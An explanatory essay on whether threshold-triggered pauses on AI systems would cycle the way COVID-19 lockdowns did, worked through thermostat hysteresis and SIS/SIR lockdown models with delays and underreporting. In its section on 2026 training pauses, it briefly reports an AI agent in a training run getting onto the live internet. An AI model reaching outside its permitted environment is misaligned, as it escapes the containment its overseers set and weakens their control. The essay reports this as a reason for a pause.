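# Threshold-triggered pauses on AI deployment, and whether they would cycle as lockdowns did

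## What is a threshold-triggered pause, and what would it mean for one to cycle?

In a threshold-triggered pause, an authority stops an activity when a measured quantity rises above a set level and lets it resume when the quantity falls below a second, lower level. The familiar comparison is the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021, when governments imposed restrictions as COVID-19 cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. An AI version would suspend a system once reports of serious harm reached a set number and restore it once the reports subsided.

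Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the industry leaders who support the idea. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that he also called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching gains in safety.

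A known weakness of threshold rules is that they can switch on and off indefinitely. In epidemic models, they produce repeated waves of infection, each with its own lockdown. It is much less clear whether an AI pause would do the same. The easiest example to start with is a household thermostat.

### Why a heated room never settles

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room cools to 18°C and off when the room warms to 21°C. If it is 5°C outside, the room would eventually reach 30°C with the heater left on, or 5°C with it left off. Neither of those resting temperatures lies between 18°C and 21°C, so the room always reaches a threshold, and the heater switches, before the temperature can settle.

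The timing follows from Newton's law of cooling, by which a room closes the distance to its resting temperature at a speed proportional to that distance. The time it takes to go from temperature A to temperature B is

τ × ln[(R − A) / (R − B)]

where R is the resting temperature and τ is a constant that depends on the building. Take τ as ten hours. Warming from 18 to 21 takes 10 × ln(12/9), or 2.9 hours. Cooling back to 18 takes 10 × ln(16/13), or 2.1 hours. The room therefore repeats itself every five hours, with the heater on for 58 percent of the time.

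The same thermostat would not cycle on a day when it is 19°C outside, because the room would cool to 19°C and stay there, which is not cold enough to turn the heater back on. Nor would it cycle on a cold day with a heater that could only warm the room to 20°C. That heater would keep running because the room would never reach the 21°C that turns it off. The thermostat follows the same rule in both cases as in the first case, but only the first cycles. Cycling requires that the room would warm past the upper threshold if the heater stayed on and cool past the lower one if it stayed off. Similarly, a pause cycles only if measured harm rises past the upper threshold when the activity is running and falls past the lower one when it is stopped.

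A thermostat has two thresholds because, with only one, the smallest change in temperature would switch the heater on or off. Engineers call the resulting rapid switching chattering. In IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), Dennis Bernstein described a thermostat set to 70°F that turns the furnace on at 68 and off at 72. At 70 the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the house has been warming or cooling. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The distance between the two switching points is the threshold gap, which IEEE's *Bang-bang Control* describes as a deliberate trade of accuracy against chattering. In the room above, moving the thresholds to 19 and 20 degrees would cut the swing to one degree and the cycle from five hours to about an hour and forty minutes, so the heater would switch three times as often.

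A thermostat's cycling doesn't bother people in a house, because a three-degree swing is barely noticeable and switching the relay disrupts nothing. Cycling becomes a problem when each switch is disruptive, such as closing a country's schools or withdrawing software that businesses have built into their work.

### The parts of a pause rule

Any rule of this kind has four parts: a true state of the world, a reading of that state, two thresholds on the reading, and an action.

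| | Heated room | Lockdown | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Air temperature | Number of people now infected | Hazard: the rate of serious incidents the system would cause at full use |
| Reading | Temperature at the sensor | Confirmed cases or hospital admissions | Incident reports received over some period |
| Thresholds | On at 18°C, off at 21°C | Impose above one level, lift below a lower one | Pause above one level, resume below a lower one |
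| Action | Run the heater | Restrict contact between people | Withdraw the system, or stop training its successor |

A threshold-triggered pause starts when a measure rises to an upper threshold and ends when it falls to a lower one, as an air conditioner does. *Containing a pandemic* (te Vrugt, Bickmann and Wittkowski, 2020) describes lockdowns the same way, with one infection level that starts a shutdown and another that stops it, and notes that mathematicians also call this a "lazy switch".

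The definition of hazard includes the words "at full use" because a system that nobody can use causes hardly any incidents, however dangerous it is. A low count during a pause is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after it. An incident here means an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though reporting schemes differ on which events count.

Feedback connects the four parts, meaning that the measured result of one action decides the next. A thermostat uses feedback because it responds to the room's temperature, whereas a heater on a timer comes on at six whether the room is cold or not. A government also uses feedback when it reopens restaurants because cases have fallen.

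Feedback can produce a limit cycle, a repeating oscillation that a system sustains without an outside rhythm driving it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems with Nonlinear Functions* (2010) treats limit cycles as a particular concern in the design of feedback systems. A system with a limit cycle can settle into the same oscillation from different starting points. Whether the room starts at 10 degrees or at 28, it runs through the same five-hour loop after the first switch.

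Case counts and incident reports are slower and less exact than a living-room temperature sensor, so we need two more terms. Reporting delay is the time between an event and its inclusion in the reading that the rule uses. Suppose the thermostat uses temperatures that are half an hour old. The room keeps warming after it passes 21 and reaches 21.4 before the heater turns off, then cools to 17.4 before the heater comes back on. Overshoot is how far the true level passes a threshold in this way before the rule takes effect.

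Delay is separate from the threshold gap, although "hysteresis" comes from a Greek word for lag. Bernstein called the name a misnomer because hysteresis does not come from delay. Either delay or a threshold gap is enough to keep the room's temperature oscillating. If the thermostat has a single threshold at 19.5 degrees and the same half-hour delay, the temperature still swings between 18.8 and 20.0. Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, a physicist's review of self-sustaining oscillations, traced the idea that delay can have this effect to an 1830 paper on the human voice by the astronomer George Airy. Airy explained the steady vibration of the vocal cords by supposing that the force of the air depends on where the cords were a moment earlier.

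Actions, like readings, can lag. Te Vrugt and his colleagues assumed that a shutdown takes time to put into practice. In their model of Germany, contagion moves a little under two thirds of the way to its new level in the first five days.

The other term is reported share, the fraction of real events that enter the reading. If one incident in four gets reported, an upper threshold of ten reports corresponds to forty incidents. The unreported events can also be the ones that matter most. De Martino and Caccioli (2020), in *Epidemic oscillations induced by social network control*, split infected people into detected and undetected. Their lockdown rule responds only to detected cases, but detected people are isolated, so undetected people cause all the new infections.

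Some pause rules have an upper threshold but no useful lower one. A rule that stops training when a model becomes too capable is an example, because a finished model does not grow less capable during the pause. Such a rule needs a resumption condition, which states what someone must show before the activity may restart. The simplest resumption condition is a lower threshold, but a condition can also require a repair or a better safeguard. In that case, the quantity that ends the pause is different from the one that began it, which makes the rule less like a thermostat.

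### Repeated pauses that only look like a cycle

At least three quite different histories could explain why an AI system went offline at seemingly regular intervals, such as in March, July and November.

The pauses could form a self-sustained cycle, in which harm rises after each restart until it triggers the next stop, then falls far enough to permit another restart. The spacing is fairly regular, and anyone who knows the thresholds and how fast harm rises and falls can calculate it, as with the heated room.

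Repeated pauses could also be due to chance. Suppose a system's hazard never changes and it produces an average of three reported incidents a month, each independent of the rest. Monthly counts then follow the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events. If a rule pauses the system whenever a month brings six or more reports, the probability of a pause in any month of operation is 8.4 percent. That comes to about one pause per year of running time, with no change in the hazard. The pauses would be irregular. The next might be triggered in the first month back, and there is a 12 percent chance of none for two years of operation. Noisy sensors cause a similar problem in engineering. *Relay Control*, a set of course notes on heater control, lists measurement noise as one cause of chattering and gives two remedies, a threshold gap and a "deadtime" after each switch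 during which the controller may not switch again.

The remaining possibility is that separate outside events cause the repeated pauses. For example, someone might publish a new way around a model's safeguards, or the company might release a new version with a new fault. Each event would push the reading over the threshold independently of the previous pause. Seasons can cause repeated waves of an epidemic in the same way. De Martino and Caccioli note that earlier work on epidemic oscillations had mostly looked at seasonal forcing, whereas the waves in their model come from the lockdown rule.

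People confuse these patterns even with good data. Jenkins's main example is the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which twisted itself apart in 1940. Introductory physics textbooks often attribute the collapse to resonance, in which an outside force happens to push at the bridge's natural rhythm. According to Jenkins, the bridge's own motion shaped the swirling air that drove it, so no outside rhythm was necessary. The distinction matters for pauses because the remedies differ. Redesigning the thresholds can calm a self-sustained cycle, but it won't stop people from discovering new jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards).

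In principle, moving the upper threshold would distinguish a cycle from chance. Raising the heated room's threshold from 21 to 22 degrees lengthens the cycle from five hours to a little under seven, while raising the chance-driven rule's threshold from six reports to eight reduces pauses from one month in twelve to one in eighty-four. But a regulator is unlikely to run that experiment on a real AI system. A measure of the hazard that does not depend on the reports would be better evidence. In a cycle, the hazard rises after each restart. Under pure chance it stays flat, and with outside events it jumps on dates unrelated to the rule. Without such a measure, two or three pauses are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

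### Deployment pauses and training pauses

"Pausing AI" can mean stopping the use of a released system (a deployment pause) or stopping the building of a new one (a training pause). Customers may not notice a training pause.

Most of the prominent pauses that AI laboratories announced in 2026, by one count, were pauses in training. In August, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described one in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused training again in September after an agent in a training run got onto the live internet. This time it also halted evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).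 In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of learning, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its existing models remained as available as before, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. By Amodei's account, the delay was not a response to any incident, so no reading had crossed a threshold.

The clearest deployment pause of the year came from a US government order on 12 June, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

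The distinction matters for cycling because the two actions affect the reading differently. Withdrawing a released system stops the incidents it causes almost at once, and a count of those incidents reflects this within one reporting delay. Stopping the training of an unreleased model doesn't affect the incidents that released models cause. If public incident reports triggered a training pause, the count could stay above the lower threshold throughout the pause, much as the feeble heater runs forever without reaching 21. A training pause affects the count more directly when the incidents happen inside the training process, as OpenAI's did in September, because halting the run also stops that source of incidents.

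A pause might happen once and end for good, continue indefinitely because the conditions for lifting it can't be met, or recur every few months. The question is which features of the pause rule and the underlying hazard determine whether it cycles.

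## Why does lifting and reimposing containment at fixed thresholds produce waves?

Under an on-off lockdown rule, infections behave much like the temperature in a room with a thermostat. They rise while people mix freely until they reach the threshold for a lockdown, then fall while people stay apart until they reach the threshold for lifting it. De Martino and Caccioli derived formulas for how long each wave lasts and how many there will be. The results depend heavily on whether people can catch the disease twice.

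*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes a standard model for each case. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), recovery gives no immunity, so people can be reinfected repeatedly and the disease can persist indefinitely at a steady level. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), recovery gives permanent immunity, and the outbreak always ends.

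Both models use two rates. Infected people recover at rate γ, which makes the average infectious period 1/γ. They pass on the disease at rate β, the number of people each of them would infect per day if everyone they met were susceptible. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number R0, which is how many people one case infects in a population with no immunity. If people mix at random, and S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, infections change at the rate

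βSI − γI

in both models. So infections grow when R0 × S is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

Without containment, neither the SIS nor the SIR model produces repeated waves. With an R0 of 3, infections in the SIS model rise until two thirds of the population is infected, then stay at that level because new infections equal recoveries. In the SIR model, infections rise and fall once. As *Heterogeneous risk attitudes and waves of infection* (Fujii, Nakata and Ojima, 2024) explains, the susceptible share can only fall, and once it drops below 1/R0, infections decline and cannot rise again.

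### A lockdown as a switch between two infection rates

De Martino and Caccioli modeled the disease as spreading through a social network, in which people are nodes and infection travels along the links between them. When the infected share of the population passes an upper threshold, I2, a central authority cuts a randomly chosen fraction q of the links. When the share falls below a lower threshold, I1, the authority restores the same links.

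On large random networks, removing a fraction q of the links changes the equations exactly as if the infection rate had dropped to 1 − q times its old value. If 95 percent of the links are gone, for example, an infected person has about a twentieth of the previous opportunities to infect someone. This assumes that people change their contacts quickly compared with the spread of the disease, and that well-connected people have no special tendency to know each other. De Martino and Caccioli could then drop the network and treat the population as well mixed, with an infection rate of β1 when society is open and a lower rate, β0, during a lockdown.

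Between the two thresholds, the infection rate depends on the past, as the furnace did at 70°F. With thresholds of 1 and 10 percent, for example, society could be open or under lockdown when 5 percent of people are infected. This dependence on the past produces the waves. If the infection rate in a well-mixed SIS model depended only on the current level of infection, infections could rise through 5 percent or fall through it, but not both, so they could not oscillate.

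In an SIR model, a population that reacts to infections without this kind of memory may not produce waves either. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (Alutto, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2025) studies people who reduce their contacts smoothly and immediately as infections (I) rise. The infection rate is proportional to 1/(1 + aI), where a measures how strongly people react. An outbreak has a single peak however large a is.

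The memory that produces waves can arise without a gap between the thresholds for imposing and lifting containment. In *A minimal model for multigroup adaptive SIS epidemics* (2024), each community locks down as soon as more than 20 percent of its own members are infected, with no separate lower threshold for reopening. Earlier work had proved that a single isolated community in this kind of model cannot cycle, but two linked communities quickly settled into a limit cycle at an R0 of about 1.33.

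Changing containment on a timetable can produce similar waves. Silva, Cantin and colleagues (2020), in *Complex network model for COVID-19*, proved that infections can swing between almost none and almost the endemic level when the model's parameters change at set times. These swings are not a limit cycle, because the external schedule sets their rhythm.

### When the waves never end

For the SIS model, De Martino and Caccioli found that infections settle into a limit cycle if

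β1 > γ > β0 and I2 < 1 − γ/β1.

For waves to occur, infections must grow when society is open and die away during a lockdown, and the upper threshold must be below the level where infections would stop growing by themselves.

If β1 is below γ, people recover faster than they infect others even when society is open, so the disease disappears. The authority might impose one lockdown if infections start above I2, but it would never need another.

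If the upper threshold is too high, infections never reach it. With an R0 of 3, infections level off at 67 percent, so a rule with an upper threshold of 70 percent never triggers containment.

A weak lockdown, where β0 is above γ, can still produce a cycle, depending on the thresholds. Starting from an R0 of 3, cutting 60 percent of contact leaves a reproduction number of 1.2. Infections then fall towards 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17 percent, and stay there. If the lower threshold is 5 percent, the lockdown never ends. But if the thresholds are 20 and 30 percent, infections fall below the lower one, society reopens and the cycle continues. For the cycle to continue, it is enough that infections under lockdown would settle below the lower threshold, which is a weaker condition than γ exceeding β0.

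*Dynamics of SIR model with heterogeneous response to intervention policy* (Rachinskii and Rouf, 2021) shows that waves can continue indefinitely when restrictions don't push the basic reproduction number (R0) below 1. It applies the same two-threshold rule to an SIR model with births and deaths, so new susceptible people keep arriving. Restrictions lower R0 from 2.38 to 1.38. Infections would eventually settle at 2.9 percent of the population without restrictions and at 1.3 percent with them. If both thresholds lie between those two levels, infections cycle indefinitely, because they reach the upper threshold before settling at 2.9 percent and the lower threshold before settling at 1.3 percent.

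Thresholds slightly outside that range still produced a cycle, because infections in this model overshoot their resting level before settling and can reach a threshold just beyond it. Raising the upper threshold much further let infections settle with society open, and lowering the lower threshold much further made restrictions permanent.

People enter and leave the population very quickly in this example, though. If an infection lasts two weeks, the example's numbers imply that the average person stays in the population for only about 38 weeks. In a real population, births and deaths would replenish the supply of susceptible people far more slowly. Fading immunity could replenish it faster, which would make the disease behave more like SIS.

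### How long each wave lasts

The length of a wave follows from the growth rates. While infections are a small share of the population, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections in an open society grow exponentially at rate β1 − γ. Since β1 is R0 × γ, the time they take to climb from I1 to I2 is

ln(I2/I1) / [γ(R0 − 1)].

If the lockdown stops nearly all transmission, infections then decay at the recovery rate, and falling back to I1 takes

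ln(I2/I1) / γ.

Adding the two gives De Martino and Caccioli's approximation for the full period:

T ≈ [ln(I2/I1) / γ] × R0 / (R0 − 1).

Their example has an R0 of 3, an upper threshold 100 times the lower one, and an infectious period of two weeks. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the lockdown lasts 4.6 × 14, or about 64 days. Infections grow twice as fast as they decay, so the open phase lasts half as long, about 32 days. The full wave takes about 97 days, two thirds of it under lockdown.

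The table applies the same approximation to other cases. In the last row, each case still infects half a person on average during lockdown, so infections decay at half the speed.

| | Days open | Days closed | Full wave | Share of time paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 of 3, thresholds 100-fold apart, total lockdown | 32 | 64 | 97 | 67% |
| Thresholds only 10-fold apart | 16 | 32 | 48 | 67% |
| R0 of 6 | 13 | 64 | 77 | 83% |
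| Lockdown reproduction number of 0.5 | 32 | 129 | 161 | 80% |

Moving the thresholds closer together can halve the length of each wave, but it doesn't change the share of time spent under lockdown. Infections end each cycle at the level where they began, so growth and decay have to cancel out. With a total lockdown, that requires being locked down for 1 − 1/R0 of the time. The authority can choose between a few long lockdowns and many short ones, but the total time under lockdown will be about the same. A more infectious disease or a leakier lockdown increases that total.

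The approximation works well as long as the upper threshold is low. With thresholds of 0.1 and 10 percent, it gives an open phase of 32 days, and De Martino and Caccioli's exact formula gives 33. With thresholds of 0.5 and 50 percent, the exact formula gives 42 days, because the spread slows when many of the people an infected person meets already have the disease.

### Why the waves run out when recovery brings immunity

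In the SIR model, each wave leaves fewer people to infect. The authority can keep reopening and closing for a while, but eventually an outbreak in an open society peaks below the upper threshold, so there are no more lockdowns.

De Martino and Caccioli counted the lockdowns using a quantity that stays constant whenever the infection rate does. In an open society, this is

I + S − (ln S)/R0.

The part that depends only on susceptible people is F = S − (ln S)/R0. When infections rise from I1 to I2, F must fall by I2 − I1. During a total lockdown nobody becomes infected, so S and F stay constant while infections drop back to I1. Each wave therefore reduces F by I2 − I1.

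The supply of F is limited. It is 1 at the start, when everyone is susceptible, and falls to (1 + ln R0)/R0 when the susceptible share reaches 1/R0, the point at which infections stop growing. Dividing what is available by what each wave uses gives the number of lockdowns:

n = [1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0] / (I2 − I1), rounded down.

The numerator of this fraction is also the share of people who would be infected at the peak of an epidemic with no lockdown. For an R0 of 3 it is 30 percent, so a threshold gap of 10 percentage points would lead to three lockdowns. With the same gap, an R0 of 2 would lead to one lockdown and an R0 of 6 to five.

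Three is a rough figure. The value before rounding is 3.005, and the formula treats the first wave as starting from I1, like the later ones. An epidemic that starts from a handful of cases has to climb from near zero to I2, which uses up slightly more of F. With thresholds of 1 and 11 percent, this reduces the number of waves from three to two. De Martino and Caccioli gave three plus or minus two waves for a gap of 10 plus or minus five percentage points.

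The length of a wave depends on the ratio of the two thresholds, and the number of waves depends on the difference between them. For example, lowering I1 from 1 percent to 0.1 percent while keeping I2 at 10 percent doubles the length of a wave in the approximation above, but it hardly changes the number of waves because the difference only grows from 9 percentage points to 9.9.

### What a leaky lockdown does to the count

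Real lockdowns don't stop all transmission. For small values of β0, De Martino and Caccioli corrected the count by dividing it by a number x, where

1 − β0/β1 ≤ x ≤ 1 − β0/β1 + β0/γ.

This is the bound they derived in their appendix. In their main text, the second β0/β1 has a plus sign, which does not match the derivation.

Leaks reduce the number of lockdowns, because people who catch the disease during a lockdown can't be infected again in the next wave. The bound alone seems to allow for either more lockdowns or fewer, since x can be below or above 1. But the derivation gives x for each wave as 1 − β0/β1 + (β0/γ)S, with S measured at the end of the lockdown. Another outbreak can start only if S is above γ/β1, and for any such S, x is greater than 1.

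Scala (2021), in *The mathematics of multiple lockdowns*, provides an independent check. In his SIR example, R0 is 3 and the authority locks down when 10 percent of people are infected. The lockdown lowers the reproduction number to 0.7 and lasts until infections have practically vanished. The correction above would give between 2.0 and 3.9 lockdowns, although 0.7 is rather large for a formula that assumes a small β0. Scala found two lockdowns and three outbreaks.

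His equations show why there is no third lockdown. About 72 percent of people are still susceptible after the first lockdown and 45 percent after the second. Infections can still grow at that point, because 3 × 0.45 is more than 1, but the last outbreak peaks at under 2 percent infected, far below the threshold for a lockdown.

In Scala's example, the repeated lockdowns also reduce how many people eventually catch the disease. By the end, 76 percent have had it, compared with 94 percent if nobody intervenes. Herd immunity, the point at which infections can no longer grow, requires at least 67 percent of people to be immune. An uncontrolled epidemic goes well beyond this level because so many people are still infectious when it gets there.

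*Testing lockdown measures in epidemic outbreaks through mean-field models* (Rozan, Bouzat and Kuperman, 2023) also found that stricter lockdowns led to more lockdowns. Its model adds an incubation period and a network structure to SIR. The authority locks down when 10 percent of people are infectious and reopens after seven consecutive days below that level. Everyone normally has 15 contacts a day. Reducing this to between 2.5 and 4.3 during lockdowns led to two lockdowns, and reducing it further led to three. Requiring 70 days below the threshold instead of seven lowered the maximum to two, because more people caught the disease during each lockdown.

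Leaky lockdowns recur less often because more people fall ill during them, so they aren't obviously better. Rozan and colleagues did find one situation in which a stricter lockdown was worse even for health, when the authority was willing to lock down only once. If that single lockdown cut contacts below 3.5 a day, it ended early with most people still susceptible, and the second wave was higher than the first. When the authority could lock down again, the first peak was always the highest.

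All of these waves end because nothing replaces the susceptible people who become infected. In SIS models, recovered people become susceptible again, and in Rachinskii and Rouf's model, births add new susceptible people. Fujii and colleagues produced several waves without lockdowns by having cautious people gradually become less careful and join the susceptible group, but those waves also ended because the supply of cautious people was finite. For any threshold-triggered pause, it therefore matters whether a burst of harm reduces the harm that can follow.

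### Do the waves survive on a network?

In the formulas, infections are a smooth quantity in a well-mixed population. De Martino and Caccioli also simulated networks of individual people, in which infection occurs by chance.

Their smallest example was a real friendship network of 134 people at a school. The authority cut 99 percent of the links when more than 13 people were infected and restored them when fewer than two were. This produced a repeating cycle under SIS and three lockdowns under SIR, beginning on days 25, 80 and 130. The recovery rate was 0.07 per day, so going from 13 infected people to two should take about 27 days, roughly half the time between the start of one lockdown and the start of the next.

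But with so few people, the number of waves depends partly on luck. The school reopens when only one person is still infected, and that person may recover before infecting anyone. In the standard random version of these models, a single case with an R0 of 3 fails to start an outbreak one time in three. Simulating the same school again could easily produce fewer lockdowns.

Luck matters much less in a large population. De Martino and Caccioli ran 100 simulations on each of two kinds of random network with 100,000 people. In the Erdős–Rényi networks, links were placed at random and people had eight contacts on average. In the scale-free networks, most people had few contacts and a small number had a great many. Under the SIS rule, a lockdown began when 20 percent of people were infected, cut 95 percent of links, and ended when infections fell to 5 percent.

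Both kinds of network settled into a limit cycle close to the one the equations predicted, though the scale-free simulations varied more from run to run. Under SIR, both went through several waves that eventually stopped.

They tested the wave-count formula separately on the Erdős–Rényi network, using a total lockdown, thresholds of 5 and 20 percent, and four infection rates. The simulated number of lockdowns agreed with the formula. This is decent evidence that the formula describes the model, though the test was favourable because it used only four infection rates, one kind of network, and lockdowns that stop all transmission.

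Infections may be more likely to rise again after the final lockdown on scale-free networks. When Rozan and colleagues used their longer, 70-day rule, infections on a scale-free network always rose once more, but didn't reach the threshold again. On the network where everyone had the same number of contacts, there was no further wave if the lockdown was mild enough.

In all of these simulations the authority knows exactly how many people are infected and acts at once. De Martino and Caccioli dropped the assumption of complete information in their version with undetected cases, which they fitted to data from Lombardy and the Basque Country.

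## What do late and incomplete reports do to the cycle?

Case counts describe infections that happened a week or two earlier. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, fitted a model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK. Lockdowns took 9 to 12 days to show up in the daily reports, and he added two to four days for governments to decide and act. Part of this delay is the incubation time, which Bin, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Post-Lockdown Abatement of COVID-19 by Fast Periodic Switching*, put at five to seven days. They estimated that a further week could easily pass before a patient had a test result or a hospital bed.

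A reporting delay makes each wave higher and longer but doesn't change the share of time spent under lockdown. The effect of missing cases depends on whether the same fraction is missing throughout the cycle.

### Adding a delay to the formula

Suppose infections grow at rate g while society is open and shrink at rate d during a lockdown, and the authority's figures are τ days old. When the figures reach the upper threshold, I2, infections have already had τ more days to grow, so the true level is I2 × e^(gτ). When the figures fall to the lower threshold, I1, the true level is down to I1 × e^(−dτ). On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the bottom of the cycle to the top is therefore

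ln(I2/I1) + (g + d)τ.

Infections climb this distance at rate g and come back down at rate d, so the full period is

T = [ln(I2/I1) + (g + d)τ] × (1/g + 1/d).

Without a delay, this is the approximation from De Martino and Caccioli. In their example, with an R0 of 3, an infectious period of two weeks and a total lockdown, infections grow at a rate g of 1/7 per day and decline at a rate d of 1/14. If the figures are 14 days old, infections peak at e² (about 7.4) times the upper threshold, then fall to about a third of the lower threshold before society reopens. The wave lasts 160 days instead of 97.

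| Age of the figures | Peak, as a multiple of the upper threshold | Average number infected, as a multiple of the upper threshold | Full wave | Share of time paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.0 | 0.21 | 97 days | 67% |
| 7 days | 2.7 | 0.44 | 128 days | 67% |
| 14 days | 7.4 | 0.97 | 160 days | 67% |
| 21 days | 20 | 2.2 | 191 days | 67% |
| 14 days, with a single threshold | 7.4 | 2.3 | 63 days | 67% |

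Each extra day of reporting delay lengthens the wave by four and a half days and raises the peak by a compounding 15 percent. The average number infected is the difference between the cycle's true maximum and minimum, divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. With a 14-day delay, this average is about four and a half times as high as with up-to-date figures, for the same amount of time in lockdown.

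As with the thermostat, a rule with only one threshold still cycles if its figures are late (the last row). Setting I1 equal to I2 removes the first term of the formula, and what remains is a period of

(2 + g/d + d/g) × τ.

This comes to 63 days in the example, and it is always at least four times the delay. Moving the thresholds closer together shortens the waves, as the previous section showed, but only down to that minimum.

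A delay also makes a lockdown look at first as if it isn't working. In the example, true infections start to fall on the day the lockdown begins, but the reported number keeps rising for another two weeks, from the upper threshold to 7.4 times that level. By then, the true number has dropped by nearly two thirds.

These formulas assume that few people are infected, so that growth doesn't slow as infections rise, and that a lockdown takes full effect at once. The first assumption fails if the thresholds are high. With an upper threshold of 10 percent, the formula gives a peak of 74 percent of the population, which is above the 67 percent at which infections level off in an SIS model with this R0. The exact SIS solution gives 38 percent. With an upper threshold of 1 percent, the formula gives 7.4 percent and the exact solution gives 6.7 percent, so the approximation is reasonably good.

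A long enough delay can make a threshold rule useless. *Social adaptive behavior and oscillatory prevalence in an epidemic model* (2022) simulates people who cut their contacts some time after infections pass a threshold. Longer delays led to higher peaks and larger oscillations, and beyond a critical delay the response made no difference.

### Why the share of time paused does not change

Growth and decline have to cancel out over each cycle, just as they did without a delay. If society is open for t1 days and closed for t2, this means that g × t1 = d × t2, so the share of time paused is

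g/(g + d),

which contains neither the thresholds nor the delay.

The result doesn't depend on thresholds being used at all. Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022), in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, derived a condition that covers any pattern of restrictions, provided the susceptible share of the population hardly changes. If infections return to their starting level, the reproduction number must have averaged exactly 1 along the way. Suppose it is R0 when society is open and Rc during a lockdown. For the average to be 1, the share of time in lockdown has to be

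(R0 − 1)/(R0 − Rc),

whether the authority follows case counts or a calendar.

Faster reporting would therefore save lives without reducing the time spent in lockdown. For Germany in spring 2020, te Vrugt and colleagues used rates at which infections grew about 35 percent a day before restrictions and shrank only about 2 percent a day under them. A cycle with those rates would keep the country in lockdown 94 percent of the time.

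That figure leaves out immunity, which in an SIR model lowers the share of time in lockdown as the epidemic goes on. Late reports make this share fall faster, because they allow larger waves, which leave fewer people susceptible. They can therefore reduce the total time in lockdown, but only because more people catch the disease earlier.

### A simulated lockdown with two-week-old data

Bin and colleagues simulated the same SIR epidemic twice, with lockdowns that began when 0.2 percent of people were infected and ended when the share fell to 0.1 percent. Infections stayed between the two thresholds after the first lockdown when the data were current, but rose in waves that reached 3 to 5 percent of the population when the data were two weeks old.

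Bin and colleagues described these waves as "of the order of 20 times the threshold". This is right for the upper threshold, since 3 to 5 percent is 15 to 25 times 0.2 percent. The waves were 30 to 50 times the lower threshold.

The multiple is larger than the 7.4 in the example above because the simulated disease spreads faster. Infections that grow 20-fold in 14 days double every 3.2 days, compared with every 4.9 days in the example. Casella estimated that infections in the four countries doubled every 2.5 to 3.4 days at the start of the outbreak, and every 4.3 to 5.8 days after partial restrictions or people's own caution first slowed the spread. So a 20-fold overshoot is realistic for a population that takes no precautions. If people stayed as careful after reopening as they were just before the full lockdowns, a two-week delay would produce peaks of roughly 5 to 10 times the threshold.

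Bin and colleagues meant the simulation only as an illustration, and they used it to argue for switching according to a fixed schedule instead. But the two runs differed only in the delay, so the simulation confirms that the delay alone can produce the large waves.

### When some cases never enter the count

If a constant share of infections is reported, missing cases make the waves higher but don't change their timing. If the authority hears about one infection in four, the true number is four times the count at both thresholds. The ratio between the two levels is the same as with full reporting, so each wave takes the same time.

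Underreporting multiplies the effect of a delay. Casella thought there were probably two to three infectious people for each one who would eventually test positive. If the figures were also 14 days old, the true peak in the running example would be 15 to 22 times the upper threshold.

An authority that knows what share of infections is reported can correct for it by lowering both thresholds. If it doesn't know the share, the rule may never trigger. With an R0 of 3 and an upper threshold of 20 percent, if only one in four infections is reported, 80 percent of people would have to be infected before a lockdown, which is more than the SIS model ever reaches.

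The timing also changes if the share of cases reported changes during the cycle. If the share is p2 when the lockdown begins and p1 when it ends, the logarithmic height of the cycle grows by ln(p1/p2). Suppose laboratories can't keep up as cases rise, so the authority detects twice as large a share of cases at the end of a lockdown as at the start. In the running example, this lengthens the wave by about 15 days, as much as another 3.2 days of delay would. If the share halves instead, the wave is about 15 days shorter, because the authority reopens while infections are still twice as high as it believes.

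The version of De Martino and Caccioli's model with undetected cases produces a changing share even though nothing about the testing changes. If U is the number of undetected cases and K the number of detected ones, their equations are

dU/dt = βSU − (γ + r)U

dK/dt = rU − γK.

Here r is the constant rate at which testing finds undetected people. The lockdown rule depends on K, although only U causes new infections.

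When a lockdown begins, undetected cases (U) start to fall at once. Detected cases (K) keep rising for a while, because testing is still finding people who caught the disease earlier, and then fall more slowly than U. De Martino and Caccioli estimated an r of 0.0084 per day for Lombardy. With that rate in the running example, detected cases rise for more than a week after the lockdown begins, even though the authority learns of each one instantly. The ratio of detected to undetected cases goes from about 1 to 25 at the start of the lockdown to 3 to 2 by the end.

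The lockdown then lasts about 102 days, instead of the 58 it would have lasted if detected cases had stayed in proportion to undetected ones. The full wave grows from 92 days to 163, and society is still closed for 63 percent of it, as g/(g + d) predicts. This lag keeps society closed until undetected cases have fallen by a factor of about 3,600 instead of 100, but it doesn't raise the peak as a reporting delay does.

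The lag arises because K counts everyone who has tested positive and not yet recovered. New detections per day equal rU, which rises and falls in step with the undetected cases. A rule based on new detections would therefore have no lag in this model, so which number the rule uses can matter as much as how quickly that number is reported.

In Casella's data, reported active cases kept rising after lockdown, peaking at 8 times their level at lockdown in Italy and 10 times in France. Reporting delay caused part of this rise, but patients were also counted as active for about a month after they had stopped infecting others.

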